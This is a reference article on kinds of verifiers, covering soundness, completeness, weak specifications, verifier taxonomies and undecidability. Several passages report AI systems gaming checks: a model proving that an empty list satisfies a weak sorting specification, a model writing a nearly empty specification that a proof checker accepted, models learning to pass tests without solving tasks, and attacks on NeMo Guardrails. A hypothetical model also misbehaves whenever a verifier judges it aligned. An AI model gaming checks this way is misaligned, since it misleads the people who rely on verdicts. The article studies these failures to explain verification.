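# Kinds of verifier: who or what can check that a system meets its specification

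## What is a verifier, and what is its verdict worth?

A verifier is any agent or procedure that examines a system, or evidence about a system, and returns a verdict on whether the system meets a stated requirement. Examples include the tests a programmer runs before a release, a referee who reads a mathematical proof, a program that searches other programs for faults, an audit firm, and a language model that grades another model's answers. Few people have studied verifiers as a class. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2016) pointed out that proof theory has a developed account of proofs but almost none of verifiers. He described the mathematical verifier as an agent that goes through a proof step by step from its axioms.

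The system is the thing being checked: a program, a machine, a proof or a trained model. The specification is the requirement the verifier checks it against, and a system that meets its specification is compliant. The verdict is "accept", "reject" or "unknown". An "unknown" is different from a rejection, and *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes how it arises when checking neural networks. The method computes upper and lower bounds on a network's outputs, since nobody can try every possible input. If the worst case within the bounds satisfies the requirement, so does the network. If the bounds are too loose to settle whether it does, the network may still be compliant, so the verdict is "unknown".

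### Certificates, provers and the trusted base

Someone often has an interest in the verdict. The prover, the party that supplies evidence to the verifier, may be dishonest. Evidence that makes checking an answer easier than finding it is called a certificate (or witness).

One way to check the claim that 8,633 is not prime is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one leaves no remainder, which first happens at 89, the twenty-fourth prime. If a prover supplies the factors 89 and 97 as a certificate, the verifier only has to multiply them. With numbers of many hundreds of digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a moment, but no known method can find the factors of a well-chosen number of that size on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover, because the multiplication shows whether the factors are correct.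 However, a failed check doesn't show that the claim is false. If the prover offers 87 and 99, the verifier should reject the certificate because their product is 8,613, but this doesn't show that 8,633 is prime.

Even this small verdict is right only if the arithmetic was right and the number on the page was the number in dispute, and nobody checked either. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a verdict to be right but that the verifier does not check. For a program verifier, it can be large. Verus, a verifier for programs in the Rust language, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. A mistake in the translation or the solver could let a faulty program through. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), which uses Verus to train a code-writing model, therefore claims Verus's guarantee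 only "up to the trusted computing base".

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a system that violates the specification. It is complete if it accepts every system that meets the specification. Wilf and colleagues express both properties using the set Y of programs that meet a given specification and the set Z of programs that the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if Z is a subset of Y, and complete if Y is a subset of Z.

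A test suite is an example of an unsound verifier. If a program is meant to tell whether a number is prime, and the only test is that it should answer "true" for 3, then a program that answers "true" for 3 and "false" for everything else passes. A second test could catch that program, but no finite list of tests covers every whole number. The suite is still complete if its tests are right, because a correct program passes all of them.

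Verus errs in the other direction. It accepts only programs it can prove correct, so it rejects some correct ones. Better engineering can let it accept more of these, but never all, because a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 rules out any general-purpose program analysis that is both sound and complete. In practice, programmers help Verus find a proof by adding annotations, such as a statement that holds on every pass through a loop. These annotations are certificates that let Verus accept a correct program it would otherwise reject, without changing the program's behaviour.

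Soundness and completeness are each worthless alone. Bertrand Meyer, in Communications of the ACM, notes that a bank's fraud protection is perfectly sound if it refuses every card payment and perfectly complete if it approves every one. If he had to choose, he would generally sacrifice some completeness, because a missed fault does more damage than a false alarm. He also warns that programmers soon abandon a tool if they have to search through many spurious findings for the useful ones.

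Some of the literature on bug-finding tools swaps the meanings of "sound" and "complete". The coding standard of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University calls an analysis tool complete if it finds all violations of a guideline and sound if it raises no false alarms. *What's the Difference Between Sound and Unsound Static Analysis?*, in the trade magazine Electronic Design, cautions that some people call a tool sound when they mean only that all its findings are real bugs. In a talk abstract, Smaragdakis (2016) reports that researchers also use "sound" in different ways. A sound static analysis (which reads the program without running it) catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis (which watches the program run) typically warns only of true ones.

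Both usages of "sound" are legitimate. A verifier reports that a system has no violations, a bug finder reports that it has found one, and people on each side call a tool sound when what it reports is always true. As Smaragdakis puts it in lecture slides, a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. Meyer shows that the right word can also depend on how a tool is used. An analyser that wrongly labels reachable code as dead is incomplete if it only advises programmers on style, because it has raised a false alarm, but unsound if a compiler uses it to delete dead code, because the compiler will delete code that the program needs. It is clearer to ask which error a tool excludes. From here on, a sound verifier is one that excludes wrong acceptances.

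### A program that must sort a list

All of this assumes that the specification is right, but specifications can be wrong. *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language built around specifications, calls sorting the canonical example for any specification language. The obvious specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is "the output is in ascending order". But a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no two items in the wrong order.

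A repaired specification can still be too weak. As an example of a partial requirement, *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) says that a sorting program's output should have the same length as its input. Adding this to the requirement of ascending order rules out a program that always returns an empty list, but not one that returns the right number of zeros. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, fixes this. *Djinnlang* does so by defining the permutations of a list (its possible rearrangements) and requiring the output to be one of them. It also requires a proof that "less than or equal to" is a total order on the items, so that the sorted result is unique. A specification in plain English would probably leave out that assumption.

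The empty-list solution has occurred in practice. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by variation and selection. One anecdote concerns GenProg, a tool that repairs faulty programs in this way. The tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, and the evolved program passed them by always returning an empty list.

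Seven years later a language model did the same thing to a proof checker. For *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled 12,504 formal specifications and had language models write programs for them, together with machine-checkable proofs. One specification was meant to describe a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The second requirement was evidently meant to make the program keep the items, but it doesn't, because a number that occurs once in the result is already in the result. It requires only that every item in the output come from the input and not repeat. The model returned the empty list with a proof that this met the specification, and the checker accepted the proof.

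The checker was right that the program meets the specification, so this was not a failure of soundness, and a more careful checker would have returned the same verdict. A verifier errs when it gives a wrong verdict about the specification it was given, whereas a specification is in error when it differs from what people wanted, which even a perfect verifier would not catch. Engineers use "verification" for checking whether the system meets the requirement and "validation" for checking whether the requirement is the right one.

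Which error has occurred depends on what was written down as the specification. If GenProg's users had a full specification of sorting and used the tests to check programs against it, the tests were an unsound verifier. If the tests were the whole specification, the specification was wrong. An unsound verifier can even do better than a sound one when the sound one checks an incomplete specification. Wilf and colleagues illustrate the advantage of proof over testing with a sorting program whose only formal requirement is that the output be sorted. An empty list would meet that requirement, but it would fail one of the three tests printed beside the requirement, which expects 3, 2, 2, 1 to come out as 1, 2, 2, 3.

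Bursuc and colleagues inspected five accepted solutions for each combination of programming language and data source. They judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from one formal language to another. So for about a quarter of the inspected programs, the proof showed something other than what the task's original author had in mind. The sample is small, and the share in the whole benchmark may well be lower, because the sample includes only successes and a weak specification is easier to satisfy than a strong one.

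A correct program can have a wrong specification. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of competitive-programming problems, describes a task in which a program must find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list. Claude Opus 4.7 had to write the specification, the program and the proof. Its program was correct, but it specified and proved only that the result has two entries, and Verus accepted the proof. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same task, but Verus rejected its attempt because the proof did not make enough use of the fact that the list was sorted. Scoring the two models by Verus's verdict alone would have favored the nearly empty specification. The benchmark avoids this by testing specifications separately, and Claude's failed those tests.

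*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check in the verification language Dafny. When Dafny verifies a call to a program, it uses the program's specification and ignores the code. It can therefore prove an assertion that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3 only if the specification is strong enough to imply that result. A specification that requires only ascending order is too weak. In that study, programs whose postconditions (the required properties of the output) were weak or missing passed verification and then failed such assertions. The researchers also added assertions that should fail and treated any that succeeded as a sign of a problem. These methods catch many bad specifications, but the expected answers still come from a person's idea of what the program is for, which is not available to any verifier.

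### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose now that the specification is right and the verifier imperfect. How much should an acceptance raise anyone's confidence? The answer takes three numbers. Let p be the share of compliant systems among those that come in for checking, a the rate at which the verifier accepts compliant systems, and b the false acceptance rate, which is the probability that it accepts a system that violates the specification. Bayes' rule then gives

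P(compliant | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The numerator is the share of all systems that are both compliant and accepted, and the denominator is the share that are accepted, whether compliant or not. For example, a verifier with a = 0.9 and b = 0.05 might check 2,000 systems.

| Compliant share before the check (p) | Compliant systems accepted | Violating systems accepted | Compliant share of the accepted |
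|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | about 95% |
| 0.05 | 90 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | about 49% |
| 0.01 | 18 of 20 | 99 of 1,980 | about 15% |

The verifier is the same in each row, and an acceptance multiplies the odds of compliance by a/b, here 18. If the odds are very poor before the check, they are still poor after an acceptance. At p = 0.05, the odds are 1 to 19 before the check and 18 to 19 after an acceptance, slightly worse than even.

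When compliant systems are rare, lowering b can improve the verdict far more than raising a. At p = 0.05, raising a from 0.9 to 1 increases the probability that an accepted system is compliant only from 49% to 51%. Reaching 95% with a still at 0.9 would require lowering b from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 400. A sound verifier has b = 0, so every system it accepts is compliant, whatever p is.

A published accuracy figure can hide this dependence. Meyer proposes to measure how sound an analysis is by dividing the number of desirable cases it passes by the number of all cases it passes. That ratio is the left-hand side of the formula, so the same verifier from the table would score 95% on one collection of systems and 15% on another. The values of a and b transfer better between collections.

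Even b may not carry over to a new setting, because it is an average over the faulty systems that the verifier actually receives. A check for ascending order alone may have a low false acceptance rate on sorting programs written by people, because it catches many of their slips, such as a comparison the wrong way round. But if an automatic search generates programs and keeps whatever passes that check, the faulty programs that reach the user are all ones the check accepts, such as a program that always returns an empty list. Wilf and colleagues give this as a reason not to train code-writing models on test results, since a model can learn to pass the tests without solving the task. A false acceptance rate measured on honest mistakes may greatly underestimate the rate for a prover that searches for anything the verifier will accept.

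## How have verifiers been sorted into kinds?

Yampolskiy's classification of verifiers is the broadest, and it began with a question from physics. In 2015 the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which brings physicists together with other researchers, invited proposals on "the physics of the observer". For a conference in Banff the next year, it asked what an observer in physics is and what properties observers must have. Many physicists had preferred to leave the observer out. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's associate scientific director, answered that "in some cases it really does matter what the observer is", according to the John Templeton Foundation.

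Yampolskiy considered the proof verifier the mathematical counterpart of the observer and thought that most of the institute's questions applied to it as well. Both need a physical form, as hardware or software, to do anything. But the analogy is limited. In relativity, two observers moving past each other can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time, and both can be right. If two verifiers disagree about whether a program meets the same specification, one of them is wrong. Yampolskiy lists the formal relationship between verifiers and observers as an open problem.

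### Domain, type and property

Yampolskiy sorts verifiers in three ways. The first is by domain, or what they check. A software verifier checks whether a program is correct, and even a compiler does this in a limited way by checking syntax. An AI verifier checks how an intelligent system behaves in environments its designers did not know about. A scientific theory verifier checks whether the output of a computer simulation of a theory matches real-world measurements. (Yampolskiy also argues, contentiously, that a hypothesis nobody can simulate should remain tentative.) An NP solution verifier is a fast algorithm for checking certificates, such as multiplying two factors to show that 8,633 is not prime. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of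 the problem's size.

These domains overlap heavily. An AI verifier is by definition a kind of software verifier. Yampolskiy argues that software verification is a special case of checking theorems, because the Curry–Howard correspondence matches programs to proofs. The NP solution verifier is hardly a separate domain, since certificates can appear in any of the others.

Yampolskiy also describes an "NP-completeness verifier" as checking a reduction (a translation of one problem into another) from a new problem to a known problem in NP, which is the wrong direction. Such a reduction shows only that the new problem is no harder than the known one. Proving that a problem is NP-complete, and so among the hardest in NP, also requires a reduction from a known NP-complete problem to the new one.

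The second way to sort verifiers is by type. A verifier may be a human mathematician, historically the default for proofs, or the mathematical community as a whole, in which individuals' unusual opinions have less influence. It may be a mechanical verifier, by which Yampolskiy mainly means an automatic proof checker, or a hybrid, usually a mathematician with a mechanical assistant. The last two types are hypothetical. An oracle verifier could consult an imaginary machine that answers questions no program can answer. A superintelligent verifier could check all "decidable proofs", particularly those that a superintelligent AI constructs.

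That last definition is weaker than it seems. With enough time and memory, a simple proof checker could mechanically check a formal proof of any length against fixed rules. A superintelligent verifier would presumably be faster, or better at following informal arguments, but neither is part of the definition. The list of types also mixes what a verifier is made of ("human" and "mechanical") with what it can do ("oracle" and "superintelligent"). It has no obvious place for a language model of ordinary ability that grades another model's answers.

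The third way is by property, and here Yampolskiy gives eight examples.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Axiomatically correct | People accept the verifier's verdicts without justification, as they accept an axiom |
| Designated | Only the verifier that the other party has named can get confirmation that the proof is correct |
| Honest | The verifier follows the agreed protocol and doesn't try to extract the prover's secrets |
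| Probabilistic | The verifier examines more and more parts of a proof and arrives at a probability that the theorem is correct |
| Relative | The verifier has confirmed a particular theorem, which other verifiers might not confirm |
| Gradual | The verifier works out what percentage of a program's statements already have a guarantee of safety |
| Meta-verifier | The verifier can check whether other verifiers are correct |
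| Self-verifier | The verifier can check its own accuracy |

Some of these terms don't really describe properties of the verifier. "Axiomatically correct" describes the attitude of the people who rely on it, so the same program could be axiomatically correct to some users and suspect to others. "Honest" and "designated" describe a verifier's role in an exchange with a prover. "Relative" seems to apply to every verifier, since no actual verifier's acceptance guarantees that all the others will agree.

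A self-verifier is a meta-verifier that checks itself, and Yampolskiy warns that an error could make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. He calls the meta-verifier hypothetical, which is fair if it must be able to check every verifier. But anyone who tests whether a proof checker rejects a few false proofs is already checking a verifier in a limited way.

More seriously, the list leaves out soundness, completeness and the false acceptance rate, which determine how far a verdict can be trusted. Yampolskiy presented the scheme only as a first step. He also asked whether there are undiscovered types of verifier, whether a group of verifiers can do more than its members can separately, and whether a proof could contain an attack on the verifier that reads it.

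### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Software testers have a narrower, more precise scheme. A test oracle is the procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly in a test. (Test oracles are unrelated to oracle verifiers.) The decision is easy for a program that adds two numbers, but people write many programs because they don't know the answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on ways around this difficulty, and sorts them by where the tester's knowledge of the right behaviour comes from.

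The largest group, with 317 publications, covers specified oracles, which check behaviour against a formal specification. A small example is an assertion, a condition that must hold whenever a program reaches a particular point.

Another 245 publications concern derived oracles, which testers extract from something other than a specification, such as the program's documentation or its previous version. A second program written by another team for the same task can serve as a "pseudo-oracle", and a disagreement between the two suggests a fault in at least one. Testers can also use a metamorphic relation, which connects the results of several runs. For example, since eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1, a program that computes powers of e should give results for 0.3 and −0.3 that multiply to 1, apart from rounding. The tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either result.

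Implicit oracles, covered by 76 publications, require no knowledge of what the program is for. They rely on facts that hold for nearly all programs, such as that a crash is a fault. The remaining 56 publications deal with cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues treat the human as the last resort, and much of the work in this group aims to reduce the human's labour.

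Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these groups are uncertain. A metamorphic relation, for example, is a fact about the correct function, so it could count as part of a specification. They class it as a derived oracle because testers usually find such relations by inspecting the program. They also note that a derived oracle may become a partial specification over time.

Barr and colleagues use "sound" to describe an oracle's verdict on a test run, not on the whole program. An oracle can therefore be sound while the test suite that uses it is not, as with the primality tests that try only the number 3. So sorting oracles does not fully sort test suites, which also depend on the choice of inputs.

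Language models have since added a source that the survey did not include. A model can judge an output correct without referring to a specification, a second program or a person. Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* and found that in just over half the work the oracle reached its verdict without a specification. They sort oracles by source of authority, meaning what one would cite to defend the verdict. Six of their seven sources correspond to categories or subcategories in the older survey. The seventh, which they call "model-parametric", is the knowledge stored in the model's weights.

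Mughal and Bilal separate the source of a verdict from the mechanism that produces it. "LLM as a judge" names only a mechanism, because the judging model may be applying a written requirement, a person's criteria or whatever it learned in training. Model-written assertions are also only a mechanism, since two identical assertions can come from different sources, one from a requirement and the other from a guess. Mughal and Bilal argue that the source limits how far anyone should trust the verdict. They present this as a conceptual claim and did not measure error rates to support it.

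### How strong the guarantee is

A verifier can also be graded by what we can conclude if it accepts a system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of dangerous AI systems to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. Such a guarantee needs a safety specification, a verifier, and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. They grade each of the three on its own scale, and the scale for verifiers has eleven levels.

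| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, so that different systems are comparable |
| 3 | Tests that fill in a template at random, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool keeps generating inputs to make the system fail, guided by its responses |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
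| 6 | A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | The same, combined with white-box fuzzing, so that the likeliest trouble can come first |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a formal proof that it is zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

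Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees require Level 8 or above. But the gap between Levels 8 and 9 is wide. A search that has covered 99.9% of the inputs gives little assurance of safety if an adversary can choose an input from the rest. For a sorting program, which can receive infinitely many lists, a coverage figure also requires a limit on list length or an assumption about which lists will occur.

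Level 10 makes the guarantee easier for people to check than Level 9 does, but doesn't make it stronger. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues accept that Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a few hundred lines of code can check one. People then need to understand only the checker, not the proof.

The levels specify the kind of guarantee but not its size. A verifier that reported "the probability of failure is at most 1" for every system would satisfy the wording of Level 9, but it would be as useless as Meyer's bank that refuses every card payment, and for the same reason. People and language models are hard to place on this ladder. Dalrymple and colleagues put them on the ladder for specifications, where a pool of human judges who go by intuition is at Level 1 and a specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at Level 2.

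A more recent scheme combines the source of the standard with the strength of the guarantee. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a preprint about checking the reasoning of language models, proposes six "Verification Autonomy Levels". The level depends on who or what supplies the condition being checked, and on whether acceptance means only that the proposed answers are correct or also that none is missing. If it means that none is missing, the level also depends on whether this holds for one property, for a whole class of cases or for everything.

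At L0, the only check is the model's own output stating that its work is correct. An L1 check applies a fixed rule taken from the text of the problem or the code, and an L2 check uses an objective source such as a known correct answer. L3 guarantees that nothing is missing for a single property, which requires encoding the property in a system that can decide it. L4 extends the guarantee to a whole domain, and Yin's example is the part of the Rust compiler that enforces rules about memory use. L5 would cover any property, and Yin argues that no verifier can reach it.

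Yin uses "completeness" to mean a guarantee that nothing is missing, which differs from accepting every compliant system. In one of Yin's experiments, a system answered a = 2 to a problem whose full answer was 0 and 2. The answer passed a check that substituted 2 into the equation. A second check, which solved the equation and compared the two sets of solutions, caught the omission. In the terms used here, the specification was "list every solution", and substitution was an unsound verifier for it because testing the proposed answer, however carefully, could not reveal a missing one.

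The source of truth at L2 must be independent of the model under test as well as external to it. Yin requires that its errors not be correlated with the model's, and therefore classes an answer from another language model as L0, whereas physical measurements and the results of running code can qualify for L2. This test is useful for judging any claim that one model has verified another. But Yin treats independence as a yes-or-no condition, although the errors of two models can be correlated to any degree.

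The levels have had little testing. Yin is the preprint's only author and surveyed 17 papers, 11 of them by abstract alone. No human rater other than Yin has applied the levels. Separate instances of a language model graded around 50 verification schemes by Yin's protocol and agreed well with each other, with a kappa between 0.77 and 0.84 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The models' kappa with Yin's grades was only 0.43 to 0.55. Yin concedes that agreement among language models can't establish that the grades are right, as the independence requirement would imply.

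Yin also points out that a verifier's level does not predict how well it works. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to screen another model's inputs and outputs. Yin tried two kinds of attack on it, with 30 runs of each, and reports that the input check stopped them all and the output check stopped none, although both checks are L0. Yin also built a system around a carefully tested verifier. On 20 mathematics problems, it scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the model alone scored 20 every time. The problems were too easy for verification to improve the score, but the results show that adding a verifier can make a system worse.

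### Five checks of one sorting program

The table classifies five ways of checking a program that a language model has written to sort a list of numbers. None of these checks is discussed in the sources for the schemes, so the entries come from applying each scheme's definitions, and a few are debatable. Yampolskiy's column gives only the type, because all five are software verifiers by domain.

| Check | Yampolskiy | Barr and colleagues | Dalrymple and colleagues | Yin |
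|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the program on random lists and watch for crashes | Mechanical | Implicit | Level 3 | L1 |
| Run it on random lists and compare the results with those of an independently written sorting program | Mechanical | Derived | Level 3 | L2 |
| A programmer tries a few short lists and judges the results by eye | Human | Human | Level 1 | L2, if the programmer's judgement counts as a known correct answer |
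| Verus accepts a proof that the output is in ascending order and has the same items as the input | Mechanical | None, because nothing runs | Level 9 | L3 |
| The model that wrote the program reads it and declares it correct | No clear place | None | Level 0 | L0 |

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to rank watching for crashes above judging a few results by eye. Dalrymple and colleagues would rank the crash test higher because it covers more inputs, while Yin would rank the programmer's judgment higher because the programmer knows what a sorted list looks like. Which check is better depends on the fault. A program that always returns an empty list would always pass the crash test, but the programmer would catch it on the first try. If a program crashes only on lists of more than a thousand items, the programmer would miss the fault, but a random test that included long lists would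 find it.

Yampolskiy and Dalrymple and colleagues would each class the first two checks together, since both are automatic and use random lists. Only the second can catch a wrong answer, though. Dalrymple and colleagues would record that difference on their specification ladder, so a verifier level quoted alone can mislead. The proof's level can mislead too. If the specification required only ascending order, a proof that the empty-list program meets it would still be at Level 9. If the language model had also written the specification, Yin would grade that part of the check L0 as a warning.

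The fifth check also separates Yin from Mughal and Bilal, who would call it model-parametric. If the model were given a written specification of sorting and judged the program against that, Mughal and Bilal would class the verdict as resting on the specification, regardless of who or what applies it. Yin would probably keep the check at L0, having graded NeMo Guardrails L0 even though the application's developer writes the rules and the model only applies them. That grade fits badly with Yin's principle that the level depends on the source of truth, not the judge. But it reflects a real concern, because a written rule guarantees little if the model applying it can misread it.

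### Four questions to ask of a verifier

Much of this disagreement arises because the schemes are answers to different questions. The discussion below is organized around four questions, which are this reference's own synthesis.

Verifiers differ in what they can see. Some see only a system's behaviour, as when someone runs the sorting program and looks at the output. Others can read the code, inspect a trained model's internals, or receive evidence from a prover. Dalrymple and colleagues use this distinction to separate black-box from white-box fuzzing, but none of the schemes makes it a main division. What a verifier can see limits everything else it can do, since even a perfect judge can't detect a fault that leaves no trace in what it sees.

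Verifiers can also be sorted by what does the checking, whether a program, a person, a community or a trained model. Yampolskiy's types come closest to this. The distinction matters because these verifiers go wrong in different ways. A proof checker would not skip a line as a tired referee might, but it will accept a specification that a referee would find absurd.

We also have to ask what a verifier's verdict guarantees, and against which specification. Both Dalrymple and colleagues and Yin address this with ranked levels, and researchers on test oracles also ask where the specification came from.

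Finally, verifiers differ in whom they answer to. Whoever chooses a verifier may also pay for it and may be able to replace it after an unwelcome verdict. Yampolskiy's honest and designated verifiers touch on this, but the schemes otherwise leave it out. For example, the table's entries for the programmer who tries a few short lists would be the same whether the programmer worked for the company selling the sorting program or for the customer buying it.

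## Which questions can no verifier settle?

A log of a program's activity can prove a violation of some requirements but not of others, however long the log is. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined the two kinds of requirement in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

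### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every violating run reaches a point after which no continuation could repair the violation. Mutual exclusion, for example, forbids two processes from being in a critical section of code at the same time, such as the part that updates a bank balance. If both ever enter it, the log up to that moment is enough to prove the violation.

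A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. The start of any run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so no finite log can prove a violation. Termination is an example, since a sorting program that has run for a year may still finish tomorrow. Another is starvation freedom, which requires a process to keep making progress forever. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, which a finite log can refute. For example, an eleven-second log can show that a program failed to finish within ten seconds.

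A full specification of sorting requires both partial correctness and termination. Partial correctness means that if the program stops, its output is right, and termination means that it stops. A program that loops forever on every list is partially correct, because it never returns a wrong answer.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the idea can be explained without it. Given any property P, a run is doomed once its beginning has ruled P out. The safety part is "the run is never doomed", and the liveness part is "the run either has P or is doomed". A run that satisfies both parts must have P. The second part is a liveness property because any beginning either has already doomed the run or can be continued in a way that has P.

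The two parts also need different kinds of proof. One proves a safety property by finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the bad thing. One typically proves a liveness property by finding a quantity that shrinks as the program runs and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of items still to be sorted.

### Requirements that compare runs

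Some requirements apply to a whole system and cannot be broken down into a condition on each run. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of noninterference, which requires that commands from users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. To check this, a verifier has to compare each run with another run that lacks the high-clearance commands. In a service agreement, a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. The same limit on the mean within each run is an ordinary property, since each run can be checked separately.

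Hyperproperties differ in what evidence can refute them. Observational determinism requires that if two runs look the same to a low-clearance user at the start, they continue to look the same, so a pair of logs can refute it. Generalized noninterference requires that, for any two runs, a third exists with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. No finite collection of logs can refute this, because the third run may not have happened yet.

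Removing some of a system's possible runs can also break a hyperproperty, though it never breaks an ordinary property, since the remaining runs still belong to the set the property allows. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably among the three. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. A version that always takes the third option has fewer possible runs, and it reveals the secret every time. So a design can pass a secrecy check that a faithful implementation of it fails.

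Verifiers can check some hyperproperties, however. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues extend the usual logics for describing a single run so that a specification can refer to several runs at once, and they give an algorithm for checking a model of a system against such a specification.

### Why no program decides halting

A verifier that can read a program's code can prove much more than one that sees only logs, such as that a loop must end. But even with the whole code, no program can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually halts. Alan Turing published this result in 1937, and the proof takes three steps.

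1. Suppose there is a program D that takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly answers whether p halts on x.
2. Write a program C that takes a program's text p and uses D to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If D answers "halts", C goes into an endless loop. If D answers "runs forever", C halts.
3. Run C on its own text. If D answers that C halts, C runs forever. If D answers that C runs forever, C halts. D is wrong either way, so there is no such program.

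Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to every non-trivial property of a program's behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on which output, if any, the program returns for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Sorting every list correctly is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover having fewer than 100 lines, which is a property of the program's text and which another program can easily check.

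Suppose a verifier could decide whether any given program sorts every list correctly. To find out whether some program p halts on an input x, we could write a new program that takes a list, runs p on x, discards the result, and then sorts the list by a method known to be correct. The new program sorts every list correctly if p halts on x, and otherwise never returns anything. We could therefore learn whether p halts on x from the verifier's verdict, without running the new program. Since no program can decide this for every p and x, no such verifier exists.

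The same construction works for any non-trivial property that an endlessly looping program lacks, with the sorting method replaced by a program that has the property. If an endlessly looping program has the property, the argument applies to the opposite property instead, because a verifier that decides one also decides the other.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI. They assume a perfect judge exists, a function that returns "true" or "false" for each input and output of an AI system. Even then, no program can decide for every AI system whether the judge would approve all its outputs. They illustrate this with a model that contains a copy of the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned".

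### What follows and what doesn't

Every algorithm that tries to judge all programs gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on at least one of them. But no single program defeats every algorithm, because for any one program and specification, either the algorithm that always accepts or the one that always rejects is right. The difficulty is knowing which one. Undecidability in this sense therefore applies only to questions that cover infinitely many cases, not to a yes-or-no question about one fixed program.

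A single program can still be very hard to verify for other reasons. One example is a program that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. As of 2026, nobody knows whether it halts for every starting number. Rice's theorem doesn't explain this, and someone may yet find a proof.

Acceptance and rejection also differ in difficulty. Anyone can confirm that a program halts on an input by running it until it stops, but no amount of waiting can confirm that it runs forever. A verifier can search for wrong outputs by running the program on the first list for one step, then on the first two lists for two steps each, then on the first three for three steps each, and so on. This keeps the search from getting stuck on a list for which the program never halts. If the program returns a wrong answer for any list, the search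 will eventually find it.

The search for a wrong output may take a very long time, and no algorithm can calculate an upper limit on the wait for every program. If one could, the verifier would search up to the limit and, if it found none, declare the program free of wrong outputs, which would decide an undecidable question. Nor can any sound procedure eventually confirm every program that never returns a wrong output, because running it alongside the search would decide the same question.

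An unlimited search is certain to find any failure of partial correctness in a sorting program, but it can miss failures of termination, which the full specification of sorting also rules out. The program may loop forever on some list, and in general no amount of running it can confirm that it will never finish.

### Restricting the system

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but a developer can choose to build a system from a more restricted class. Melo and colleagues propose AI systems that are guaranteed to halt. An ordinary neural network without loops always halts, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can run it on all 2^L of them and apply the judge to each output. This settles the question in principle but is rarely practical. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272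 bits, so the verifier would have to check 2^6,272 images.

Melo and colleagues also claim that guaranteeing halting makes other properties decidable. This is true of their network, but only because its inputs have a fixed size. For any program p and input x, we can write a program that takes a whole number n, runs p on x for n steps, and returns 1 if p has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This new program always halts, and it returns 1 for some n exactly when p halts on x, so no algorithm can decide for all programs of this kind whether they ever return 1.

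Real computers have limited memory, so a verifier can in principle decide whether one halts if it receives no outside input. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more than 2^M steps without halting, it has been in some state twice and will loop forever. Melo and colleagues argue that checking a finite computer requires a much larger one. For halting, the verifier needs only modest extra memory to simulate the machine and count its steps, but running up to 2^M steps takes too long for the method to be useful.

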